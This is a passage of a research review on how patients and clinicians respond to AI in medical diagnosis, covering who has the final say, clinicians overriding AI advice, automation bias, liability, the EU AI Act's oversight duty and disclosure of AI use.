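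Perhaps asking for help looked like a sign of doubt, while a technician under automatic monitoring could show her skill without asking. If so, the two sets of results agree, because in both cases people thought well of a professional whose own work they could see. But the study had only about 28 people in each of its six groups, and the technician was recording images for someone else to interpret, not making a diagnosis. The result is still a reason not to assume that patients always prefer a clinician who decides when to use the AI.

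### What patients say they prefer

Surveys have addressed the question of who has the final say more directly. They record what patients say they prefer, but because they are not experiments, they cannot show how a given arrangement affects patients' trust.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey, with 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients were asked how they would want a diagnosis made if an AI were about as accurate as doctors. Of the 12,652 who answered, 72.9 per cent wanted physicians and the AI to work together, with physicians making the final decision. Another 13.6 per cent wanted the two to have equal authority, and 2.5 per cent wanted them to work together with the AI deciding. Only 6.6 per cent wanted physicians alone, and 4.4 per cent wanted the AI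 alone.

The popular answer offers both a second reader and a human in charge. Among people who wanted both readers, 82 per cent gave physicians the last word, which helps a little to separate the two attractions. But as the question was worded, this was an easy choice, because a patient gives up little by letting the doctor decide if the AI is no more accurate. Elsewhere in the survey, 42.9 per cent agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them and 29.9 per cent disagreed, so many of the people who preferred a physician's final say probably did not consider it essential.

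The hospitals gave the questionnaire to anyone willing to complete it and collected the answers in 2023. About half of the respondents were in radiology departments. Opinion may have changed since then, possibly against AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, found that far fewer people in the later wave wanted AI to make decisions with humans standing by to intervene. Support for human decisions with AI assistance in medical diagnosis also fell.

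Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, surveyed 229 patients waiting for a CT or MRI scan at the university hospital in Cologne. On a 5-point scale, patients rated their comfort with AI in diagnosis at 3.90 if a physician supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. The figures for treatment planning were nearly the same. Few differences in this field are as large, but each patient rated both arrangements on the same form, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The unsupervised arrangement also removed the doctor altogether, so patients who disliked it may have been missing the doctor's knowledge, explanations or company as much as the doctor's power to overrule the program.

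Lennartz and colleagues also asked patients whose diagnosis should prevail if the physician and the AI disagreed. Of all 229 patients, 66.8 per cent chose the physician, 2.6 per cent chose the AI, 24.5 per cent were undecided, and the rest left the question blank. The headline figure of 96.2 per cent for the physician counts only patients who took a side. A quarter of patients did not think the question had an obvious answer, and it is hard to answer without knowing what the physician and the AI had each found.

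### When the radiologist departs from the AI

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,606 American adults. Participants imagined having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer and then read the report. In one group's report, a radiologist working alone had found a 7-millimetre nodule with a cancer risk of 1 to 2 per cent and recommended another scan in six months. In another group's report, an AI had also read the scan and agreed with the radiologist.

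In the remaining two groups, the AI and the radiologist disagreed. One measured the nodule at 7 millimetres and advised waiting. The other measured it at 9 millimetres, put the risk at 5 to 15 per cent and advised an immediate PET-CT, a more elaborate scan that uses a radioactive tracer. For some participants it was the AI that advised the scan, and for others it was the radiologist.

Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation on a 6-point scale. The average was 4.57 when the radiologist worked alone, 4.55 when the AI agreed, and 4.63 when the radiologist wanted more testing than the AI. It fell to 4.01 when the radiologist wanted less testing than the AI. Participants also rated the radiologist in this last group lower as a provider (6.82 out of 10, against about 7.5 in the other groups) and were less likely to recommend her to family and friends.

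The penalty for recommending less testing than the AI can be attributed to the disagreement, because only the AI's opinion differed between groups. The radiologist measured the same nodule and gave the same advice when she worked alone or the AI agreed with her. The lack of a penalty for recommending more testing is harder to interpret, because no group saw a radiologist working alone recommend the immediate scan. People may not mind when a radiologist disagrees with the AI in that direction, or they may dislike the disagreement but like the extra caution.

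Madanay and colleagues also asked participants whether they generally prefer to do everything possible in medical matters or only what is necessary. People who lean towards doing everything agreed more with the radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI did, compared with people who lean towards doing less. The cautious radiologist's good average therefore depends partly on the mix of participants. In this sample, people who lean towards doing everything outnumbered the others by about two to one.

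Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI finds something more serious. But their experiment does not show that people rank the AI above the doctor. When asked to choose for themselves, about 37 per cent of participants chose the immediate scan when the radiologist and the AI both advised waiting, or when a radiologist working without AI did. This rose to 52 per cent when only the AI reported a worrying finding, and to 64 per cent when only the radiologist did, although both disagreements used the same pair of measurements with the names swapped. The result fits the Cologne survey better than it first seems to, because the physician's view carries more weight, though not enough to cancel a warning of cancer from the AI.

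Patients' medical history may also matter. In the survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, women who had previously had an abnormal mammogram were more inclined than others to book further tests when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, whichever of them had flagged a problem.

The result means that a physician who overrides the AI can lose the patient's confidence only when she dismisses its alarm. The patient hears about the alarm and may hold the dismissal against her, even if she is right. A doctor who knows this has a reason to order tests that she thinks unnecessary. Participants in the experiment did not learn how accurate the AI or the radiologist was, and a program known for false alarms might well provoke a milder reaction. The radiologist also gave no reason for rejecting the AI's reading, whereas a careful doctor presumably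 would.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may also protect the physician from blame. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study in which lay people assessed a physician who had disagreed with correct AI advice. The participants penalised her more when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the advice, than when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

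### What the final say is made of

"The doctor has the final say" can be a promise to the patient that the doctor has authority over the result, thinks for herself, will depart from the program when it is wrong, and will answer for the outcome. Of these, visible independent thinking has the best experimental support so far. The lung-scan experiment shows what can happen when a physician departs from the program. Experiments that isolate authority or accountability are much harder to find.

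Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, come closest to varying authority. They asked 2,790 people in China to imagine visiting a family doctor about a persistent headache. In one version the AI only organised the patient's records and the doctor said, "I will make the decision". In another the AI proposed a diagnosis, which the doctor said he needed to confirm. In the most extreme version he said he would follow the AI's plan completely. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their willingness to keep seeing him.

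Willingness clearly falls as the AI's role grows, but it is less certain that it collapses when the doctor defers fully to the AI. Average willingness was 5.94 for a doctor who used no AI. For a doctor who used a general-purpose chatbot model, it was 5.24 when the AI organised records, 5.19 when he checked its diagnosis, and 4.16 when he simply followed it. These averages suggest that people tolerate a good deal of AI until the doctor stops judging for himself. The researchers' main statistical estimates, which adjust for participants' backgrounds and also include a specialised medical model, show a more gradual decline. In these estimates, willingness is 0.68, 1.05 and 1.27 points lower than for the doctor without AI, so the largest drop comes when AI is first introduced.

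Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of authority. As the doctor deferred more to the AI, the AI's job also grew from filing to diagnosis to a full treatment plan, and either change could have put people off. The doctor also technically kept the final say throughout, since he decided to follow the plan, but he gave up his own judgement. Participants who rated him lower for this were objecting to his choice not to use his final say.

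Only non-experimental evidence supports the role of accountability. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital and interviewed 16 patients in depth. Most of the men surveyed thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 per cent wanted it used for their own diagnosis, and another 45 per cent were unsure. In the interviews, patients insisted on an identifiable doctor who would be responsible. They were more willing to forgive a doctor's mistake than a program's, apparently because a doctor can explain herself, not because they thought doctors make fewer mistakes. Such patients might want a physician in charge even if the physician never changed the AI's output.

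Other studies vary only whether a clinician is present. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports a conjoint study of about 3,000 people in which a clinician's presence made participants 18.4 per cent more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. Because presence combines authority, judgement, accountability and company, this result does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

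An experiment to test only the effect of the physician's authority would vary whether she may depart from the program's result, and keep the program's task, its output and the order of work the same. One group of patients could read that hospital rules require her to follow the program, and another that she can overrule it. In a further version, patients could also read how often she overrules it, which patients were not told in any of the experiments discussed here.

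## Clinicians who can override AI advice: acceptance and use

Unlike her patients, a physician has to decide, case by case, whether to overrule the program, and she answers for the result.

### What raises or lowers clinicians' acceptance

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) tested three features of a fictional hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 48 hours. The 292 participants in Germany each saw a ward screen and a high-risk patient in one of eight randomly assigned versions. The program either listed the patient data behind its risk score, such as vital signs and laboratory values, or showed the score alone. It either recommended specific steps, such as changing a catheter, or gave a general call for preventive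 action. Half of the versions also asked participants to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned measures.

The explanation raised trust in the program by about 0.51 points on a 5-point scale, and the specific advice raised it by 0.26. The signature made almost no difference to trust, but it increased what the researchers call professional identity threat. They measured this threat with statements including one that the program "reduces my control over clinical decisions".

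The main estimate of that increase is 0.34 points, from a model that lets the effect of one feature depend on another. The plain difference between all participants who had to sign and all who did not is about 0.17 points. The average threat score was 1.9 out of 5, so the typical participant did not feel very threatened, whether or not they had to sign.

The explanation's effect on how threatened people felt is less clear. Among people with the same level of trust, those who saw an explanation felt more threatened, perhaps because a program that shows its reasoning looks more like a rival. But people who trusted the program more felt slightly less threatened, and in a simpler analysis the explanation had no significant overall effect.

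The signature shows how clinicians feel about responsibility, but it does not test override, because it made the decision more visibly the participant's own without changing anyone's power to reject the advice. Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students, who do not yet carry final responsibility for patients, and only eight were physicians.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 practising American physicians using the three-stage design described earlier. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman and a fictitious tool called MedAssist. In the lower-risk version, she had symptoms of ADHD, and the decision was whether to refer her to a specialist. In the higher-risk version, she had symptoms of depression, and the decision was whether to prescribe an antidepressant. The tool's description was either five or ten sentences long. The longer one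 also described the tool's origin and training data and gave a standard measure of its accuracy.

Neither the type of decision nor the amount of information significantly changed the main outcomes, physicians' confidence and their view of whether the tool had improved the patient's care. Some exploratory comparisons suggested that physicians were more cautious when the risk was higher. Those deciding on a prescription agreed less that the tool's benefits would outweigh its risks, and said they relied more on their own examination. These differences are weak evidence at best, because they were at most about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale and came from a long list of comparisons.

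Physicians who had used AI before or knew it well rated the tool's contribution to care 0.35 points higher than the others did, but they were no more willing to use it in their own practice. This experience was not randomly assigned, and physicians who like AI may have sought it out. Only about 4 per cent of those invited took part in the survey, which ran from May 2023 to January 2024. At that time, only 19 per cent of the participating physicians had used AI in clinical practice.

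An explanation raised trust in the first experiment, while extra information had little effect in the second, which may be due to the kind of information provided. A clinician can check whether a patient's vital signs support a high sepsis score, but a general accuracy figure is less useful for judging a single patient. The curves in the bicycle experiment, which were also general, did not noticeably increase uptake either. The comparison is loose, though, because students and practising physicians differ in many ways.

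Every clinician in both experiments, and in the other clinician studies discussed below, was free to reject the tool's advice. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence of how much an override right adds to acceptance, though they can show how clinicians use the right and how they feel about the responsibility that comes with it.

A direct test could repeat the exam-score choice experiments with physicians and a clinical tool. Physicians might not believe that they had to follow the tool's output, since they are used to being responsible for what they prescribe.

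### Why an override can burden the person who holds it

A physician who overrides a program, or decides not to, risks harm to a patient and perhaps her own licence.

Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital while they sorted 30 descriptions of things a decision support system might do. Many were happy to hand over tasks but wanted physicians to keep final responsibility. Some gave no reason beyond wanting to be in control, others cited their professional autonomy, and others said they needed to understand what was going on. The last reason allows AI a larger role, because a physician who holds it may follow a program's advice if it is explained well enough.

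Interviewees also gave a good reason to reject sound advice. A program may recommend the treatment with the best evidence when the patient would do better with the one her physician has practised most. The program has no information about which treatment that is.

Not all of these physicians wanted an unlimited right to override. One thought a system that blocks certain actions could be useful against "cowboys", colleagues who think they know best. Another found it dangerous that a physician could close a warning without changing anything. Clinicians may value being able to override a system and still worry about colleagues doing so.

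*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the legal side most clearly. The researchers showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The title quotes one participant on who is responsible for a prescription. Another had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted a colleague, departed from professional guidelines and was liable for the resulting harm. This participant expected courts to treat an AI recommendation the same way, as an opinion the physician has a duty to check.

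Checking a program's opinion can be harder than checking a colleague's. As one of the Ghent physicians pointed out, a colleague can give reasons and respond to objections, whereas the program only makes a suggestion. A physician who uses the program is responsible for advice that she may have no good way to test. She can compare it with her own view, but she needs the program because her own view is not always enough.

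Using the tool could also leave a record. American record systems already show safety warnings for some drugs, and physicians click to confirm they have read them. Those clicks become part of the medical documentation. The interviewed physicians did not know whether opening an AI recommendation, or ticking a box to report that it was wrong, would count in the same way in a lawsuit. They would therefore avoid consulting the tool's output or using its feedback features. One preferred to email the medical director about any errors. If many physicians avoided the feedback features, a hospital would lose some of the reports it needs to find out where its software fails.

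Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, describe two opposite ways in which liability can discourage good use of AI. If physicians expect blame for harm that follows when they disregard the AI, they may hesitate to use their own judgement. If they expect blame whatever they do, they may ignore the AI and lose its benefits. The first fear has some basis, since lay people in the mock malpractice study penalised a physician who had disagreed with correct AI advice. Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risks and that policy changes do little to alter their perception. Clearer liability rules might therefore change behaviour less than lawmakers hope.

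The two papers on liability seem to share ten interviews, so they are not independent evidence. Because the samples are small and the tool was hypothetical, the papers show what physicians worry about, but not how common each worry is or how often it would stop someone from using a real tool.

Almost all of the 19 physicians said they would consult a colleague and document the conversation even when they agreed with the AI. All but one would form their own view first, compare it with guidelines and look at the AI's recommendation last. Patients in the German eye-clinic experiment placed more trust in a similar order when the program suggested a diagnosis. Working in this order also takes time, and hospitals buy such tools partly to save time.

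### Who should prevail when clinician and AI disagree?

A right to override lets a clinician make the decision, but it doesn't settle what she should do when the AI disagrees with her. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use an invented case to examine the main answers to this question. A 75-year-old patient arrives short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners would treat the clot, but the patient has a history of bleeding in the gut and fears another bleed. Guidelines do not settle whether a clot this small needs treatment. An AI with a record about as good as human clinicians' recommends a full dose. The experienced physician would give no drug and watch the patient closely.

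Some philosophers think that physicians should defer to AI advice. Bjerring and Busch argue that if an AI system is more accurate than a practitioner, one who takes evidence seriously will follow its advice, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Grote and Berens find deference reasonable even when the physician and the algorithm are about equally confident, because the algorithm was probably trained on the opinions of several experts.

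Pozzi and colleagues reply that published accuracy figures often exaggerate how well AI performs in practice. They also point out that the physician and the program work from different evidence. The program can compare the patient with many similar ones, while the physician has heard about the fear of bleeding. She must also be able to give the patient reasons for the treatment, which is hard if her only reason is that the program recommended it.

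Laws and professional guidelines mostly let clinicians overrule AI advice, as the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association recommend. This keeps a responsible human in charge and offers some protection against the AI's errors. Pozzi and colleagues object that the rules rarely specify when overruling is appropriate, so a physician who dislikes algorithms could use the rules to reject a reliable one. Their example of a harmful override is from the Alton Towers amusement park, where staff overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system in 2015 and five people were seriously injured. They used an example from outside medicine because few researchers have documented cases in which a clinician harmed a patient by overruling correct AI advice.

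Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise in which a physician who disagrees with the AI must consult a second physician. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with a program. But treatment for a clot in the lung often cannot wait for a second opinion. The second physician may also share the first one's biases or recommend a third treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues would stop asking whether the physician or the program has the higher authority, because both can be wrong, or both partly right. In their example, the AI's recommendation might lead the physician to settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first. This is sensible advice on how to think about a disagreement, but it does not fully replace a rule for settling one. Someone still has to sign the prescription when time runs out, and in their example that is the physician.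 Their position is therefore close to giving the physician the right to overrule the AI, with a duty to take its output seriously first.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on whether the clinician or the AI is usually right when they disagree. In the reader study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379 of those 395. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104 and were right in 33.

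From these counts, the clinicians' final answers were right in 412 of the 499 disagreements, or 83 per cent. If they had always kept their first diagnosis, they would have been right in at most 46, and if they had always deferred to the AI, in between 379 and 450, depending on how often the AI was right in the cases where they rejected its advice. Keeping their first diagnosis would therefore have been far worse than using their discretion, while deferring might have been slightly better or slightly worse. This result applies to a strong program and to images with a known correct diagnosis. The decision about the patient with the blood clot has no known correct answer, and the right choice depends partly on the patient's wishes.

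### Formal and effective override

A clinician has a formal override if the rules and the software let her reject the AI's output. The override is effective if she rejects the output when it is wrong and mostly accepts it when it is right.

For yes-or-no decisions, it is easy to work out how well she has to discriminate. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Her final decisions are more accurate than the AI's alone if

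(1 − a) × (share of wrong advice she rejects) > a × (share of right advice she rejects)

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it by overriding its advice. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve on its accuracy. Suppose she catches four of the five errors but also rejects five of the 95 correct recommendations. She ends up with 94 correct decisions, one fewer than the AI.

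In the exam-score task, lay participants left the worst forecasts uncorrected, but they had no evidence that those forecasts were wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave working doctors such evidence in two experiments (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026). The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw at once whether the patient recovered.

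The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

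| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians could have ignored the labels at any time, but most kept acting on them. In Experiment 1, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with it. In Experiment 2, physicians came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

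A wrong label is hard to detect partly because acting on it can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. At the treatment rates in Experiment 1, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. This gap came entirely from her choices about whom to treat. To discover the error, she would have had to look only at the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often under both labels.

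This explanation fits Experiment 2 less well. About 21 of 30 patients recovered under each label whatever the physician did, so even the simple totals contradicted the AI, yet the ratings still differed by 20 points. Physicians may have remembered the many "high sensitivity" patients who took the drug and got better, and paid too little attention to the untreated patients who also got better.

The experiments do not show that physicians are especially credulous about AI, because no group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in lay volunteers who were not told that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment, physicians' treatment decisions did not differ significantly with their general attitudes to AI or with how reliable they thought this one was. Any authoritative label may make it harder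 to learn from experience.

Wrong advice also misled clinicians in a task much closer to their work. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They judged some photographs alone, then others with an AI recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong. Overall, the clinicians were not clearly more or less accurate with the AI than alone, because the harm from wrong advice offset the gains from correct advice.

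*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier report by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, apparently covers the same trial. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not told participants that it could make mistakes. The 210 participants in this analysis accepted an average of 39 per cent of the wrong recommendations. People without certified training in wound care, who stood to gain most from the program, accepted 46 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for people with the training. Physicians and nurses differed by only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for training and other factors.

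The inequality can be applied roughly using figures from the two reports. If clinicians rejected about 61 per cent of the wrong advice, odds ten times higher would mean that they rejected only about 6 per cent of the right advice. This ratio of about ten to one is good discrimination, and it made them far more accurate than an AI that was wrong half the time. But with the same discrimination, they would do better to always follow a program that was right more than about 91 per cent of the time.

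In other fields too, experience with the task reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

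Experts, by contrast, may reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 per cent of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Correct suggestions led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in only about 8 per cent. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI supported it. Hospitals that train staff only to distrust the AI could make such errors more common.

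### Why antibiotic prescribers resisted wrong advice

In one study, clinicians seem to have handled wrong advice well. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, recruited 42 prescribers from 23 British hospitals. Each read 12 cases of patients on antibiotic drips and decided whether each patient could switch to tablets. Every case included the standard clinical information, and some also included an AI recommendation with an optional explanation.

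In most cases, prescribers made similar decisions with and without the AI. When its advice was wrong, they often made the decision they would have made without it, and the researchers conclude that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the AI made a detectable difference, prescribers became less likely to switch patients to tablets. Prescribers opened the AI's explanations only 9 per cent of the time.

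The results most likely differed from those of the other studies because these prescribers could check the advice against the patient's data and a national decision aid for the same question. The wound clinicians had only a photograph, and the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had only a label and a series of outcomes. Those physicians could not detect the error from any single patient. They had to keep track of dozens of cases and compare the right ones.

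The prescribers were also well qualified. All regularly prescribed antibiotics, 62 per cent were consultants, and a third specialised in infectious diseases. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and the British Infection Association's mailing list, so these prescribers were probably more interested in the subject than most hospital doctors. In the wound study, too, the people with specialised training accepted less of the wrong advice.

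Clinicians might also have examined the AI's advice more closely if they had had less reason to trust it. Vinas and colleagues suspect that their physicians assumed the AI had already been validated, since the instructions did not call it experimental. The wound clinicians had no warning that their program could err, and the radiologists had first seen theirs get ten cases right in a row.

Some of the contrast may come from the size and design of the antibiotic study. Only about 21 prescribers judged each case with the AI and 21 without it. By a standard calculation, comparing groups that small reliably detects only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Wrong advice could therefore have swayed several prescribers in a case without producing a significant result. The wound study had more than a thousand decisions and compared right advice directly with wrong advice, so it was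 much more likely to detect an effect.

The advice that most clearly influenced prescribers was to leave the treatment unchanged. An unsure prescriber can easily accept such advice because it requires no new action. The study is therefore somewhat reassuring about specialists with good independent information, but much less so about a tired junior doctor judging an unfamiliar case.

### What the EU's oversight duty requires

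The formal power to reject an output is central to European law on AI oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand a system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not specify when an overseer should reject an output, a gap that Pozzi and colleagues criticise.

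Clinicians could disagree with a program like the one in the wound study, since they could enter any answer they liked. But introducing it without telling them that it makes mistakes would fit badly with the article's provisions on limits and automation bias. The experiments suggest that these provisions will do more for patients than the right to override alone, provided hospitals turn them into training and into information that clinicians can check at the bedside. A sentence about automation bias in the manual would probably not have helped the physicians who misjudged the invented drug.

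The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The later date is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, so it probably applies to most diagnostic software.

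## Telling patients that AI was used

A clinician who uses AI advice also has to decide whether to tell the patient, who often has no other way of finding out. In most disclosure experiments, people rate a doctor or a message lower once they learn that AI was used. The size of the drop varies widely, partly because the comparison groups differ. Some read nothing about AI, while others read that a human did all the work or that the doctor never uses AI.

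### Advertisements and doctor profiles

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults a fictitious advertisement for a family doctor, of the kind found on billboards or social media. One group's advertisement contained nothing about AI. The other three groups read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis and treatment, respectively. Everyone then rated the doctor on 5-point scales.

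| | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating significantly, but the drops were fairly small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly from one another. Even using AI for paperwork lowered the ratings, so people were probably not just worried about a machine making medical decisions. Reis and colleagues suggest that they may also have feared less time with the doctor, careless handling of their data or higher costs. The advertisement format may have added to the effect, because advertisements usually list selling points and a reader could infer that a doctor who advertises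 AI relies on it heavily.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, tested whether saying nothing about AI has a different effect from saying that the doctor does not use it. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that Doctor M did not use AI, used it moderately or used it extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to seek the doctor's help was 0.50 when the profile did not mention AI, 0.63 when the doctor did not use it, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use.

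Chen and Cui's main estimate compares the two groups with AI against the other two combined, one told nothing about AI and one given the promise. The moderate-use group scored 0.16 lower than the group told nothing and 0.29 lower than the group given the promise, so a researcher who made only the second comparison would report a drop nearly twice as large.

Even compared with profiles that did not mention AI, the drop is bigger than in the advertising experiment. A difference of 0.16 on this scale equals 0.64 points on a 5-point scale, while the drop for the advertisements was at most 0.46. One likely reason is that the profiles gave ChatGPT as the example of AI. Chen and Cui suspect that patients doubt the judgement of a doctor who uses a general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis.

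The aversion was similar across age groups, levels of education and political parties. People who often used AI themselves showed a smaller gap. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a later vignette study, compared physicians who said they used AI with physicians who said they never did. The penalty was larger among participants under 45, who also became less willing to pay, travel or wait for an appointment. This suggests that the problem may not fade as younger patients replace older ones, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

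### Messages drafted by AI

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through hospital websites, and some health systems let AI draft the replies to save doctors time. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions to such drafts among 1,455 members of a volunteer advisory panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Nearly all panel members were current or former patients.

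In late 2023, participants received three imagined exchanges over three weeks, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that showed a possible cancer. Each reply was written either by physicians or by a 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose replies physicians changed minimally. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers attached a note naming a human author, a note naming AI, or no note. Some participants therefore saw a note that credited an AI reply to a doctor or a doctor's reply to AI.

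On a 5-point scale, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with the AI note than with the human note, and 0.09 points lower than with no note. Readers were satisfied with 78 per cent of replies with the AI note, 81 per cent of those with no note and 82 per cent of those with the human note. The drop was not significantly larger for the possible cancer than for the refill, though the sample may have been too small to detect such a difference.

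Participants preferred the replies that AI had actually written, regardless of the note, by 0.30 points for satisfaction and 0.43 points for feeling cared for. These replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the note depended on the real author, so the two effects can be added. An AI draft with an honest note would then score about 0.21 points higher than a doctor's own reply with no note. For a hospital choosing between disclosed drafts and no drafts, the drawback of disclosure looks small.

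The German psychologists who ran the advertising experiment had earlier found that people rate identical medical advice lower when told that AI was involved. In Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people across two experiments read answers to questions on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. A label credited the answers to a physician, an AI chatbot, or both. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, though no harder to understand. Adding a physician to the AI label did not improve the ratings.

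In the second of these experiments, people were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI. Yet when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3 per cent did so after the physician label, 18.5 per cent after the AI label and 22.9 per cent after the combined label. Neither of the last two rates differed significantly from the first. Saving a link requires no commitment, though, and may show only curiosity.

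### Learning about AI during a consultation

Zondag and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, invited all 860 members of a patient panel at the University Medical Center Utrecht to a vignette experiment, and 398 took part. Some participants imagined being the parent of a baby in intensive care with possible sepsis, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In both cases a physician recommended a treatment, either alone or with AI decision support, and participants rated the physician's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7.

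The use of AI made no significant difference to any of the three ratings in the arthritis case. In the baby's case, median competence was 5.6 with AI and 5.8 without it, and median integrity was 6.0 with AI and 6.3 without it, but neither difference was significant. Among women, however, competence fell significantly from 6.0 to 5.4 and integrity from 6.5 to 5.8, while men showed no such drop. The result for women comes from 94 people, and the researchers tested five participant characteristics in each case, so it could be due to chance.

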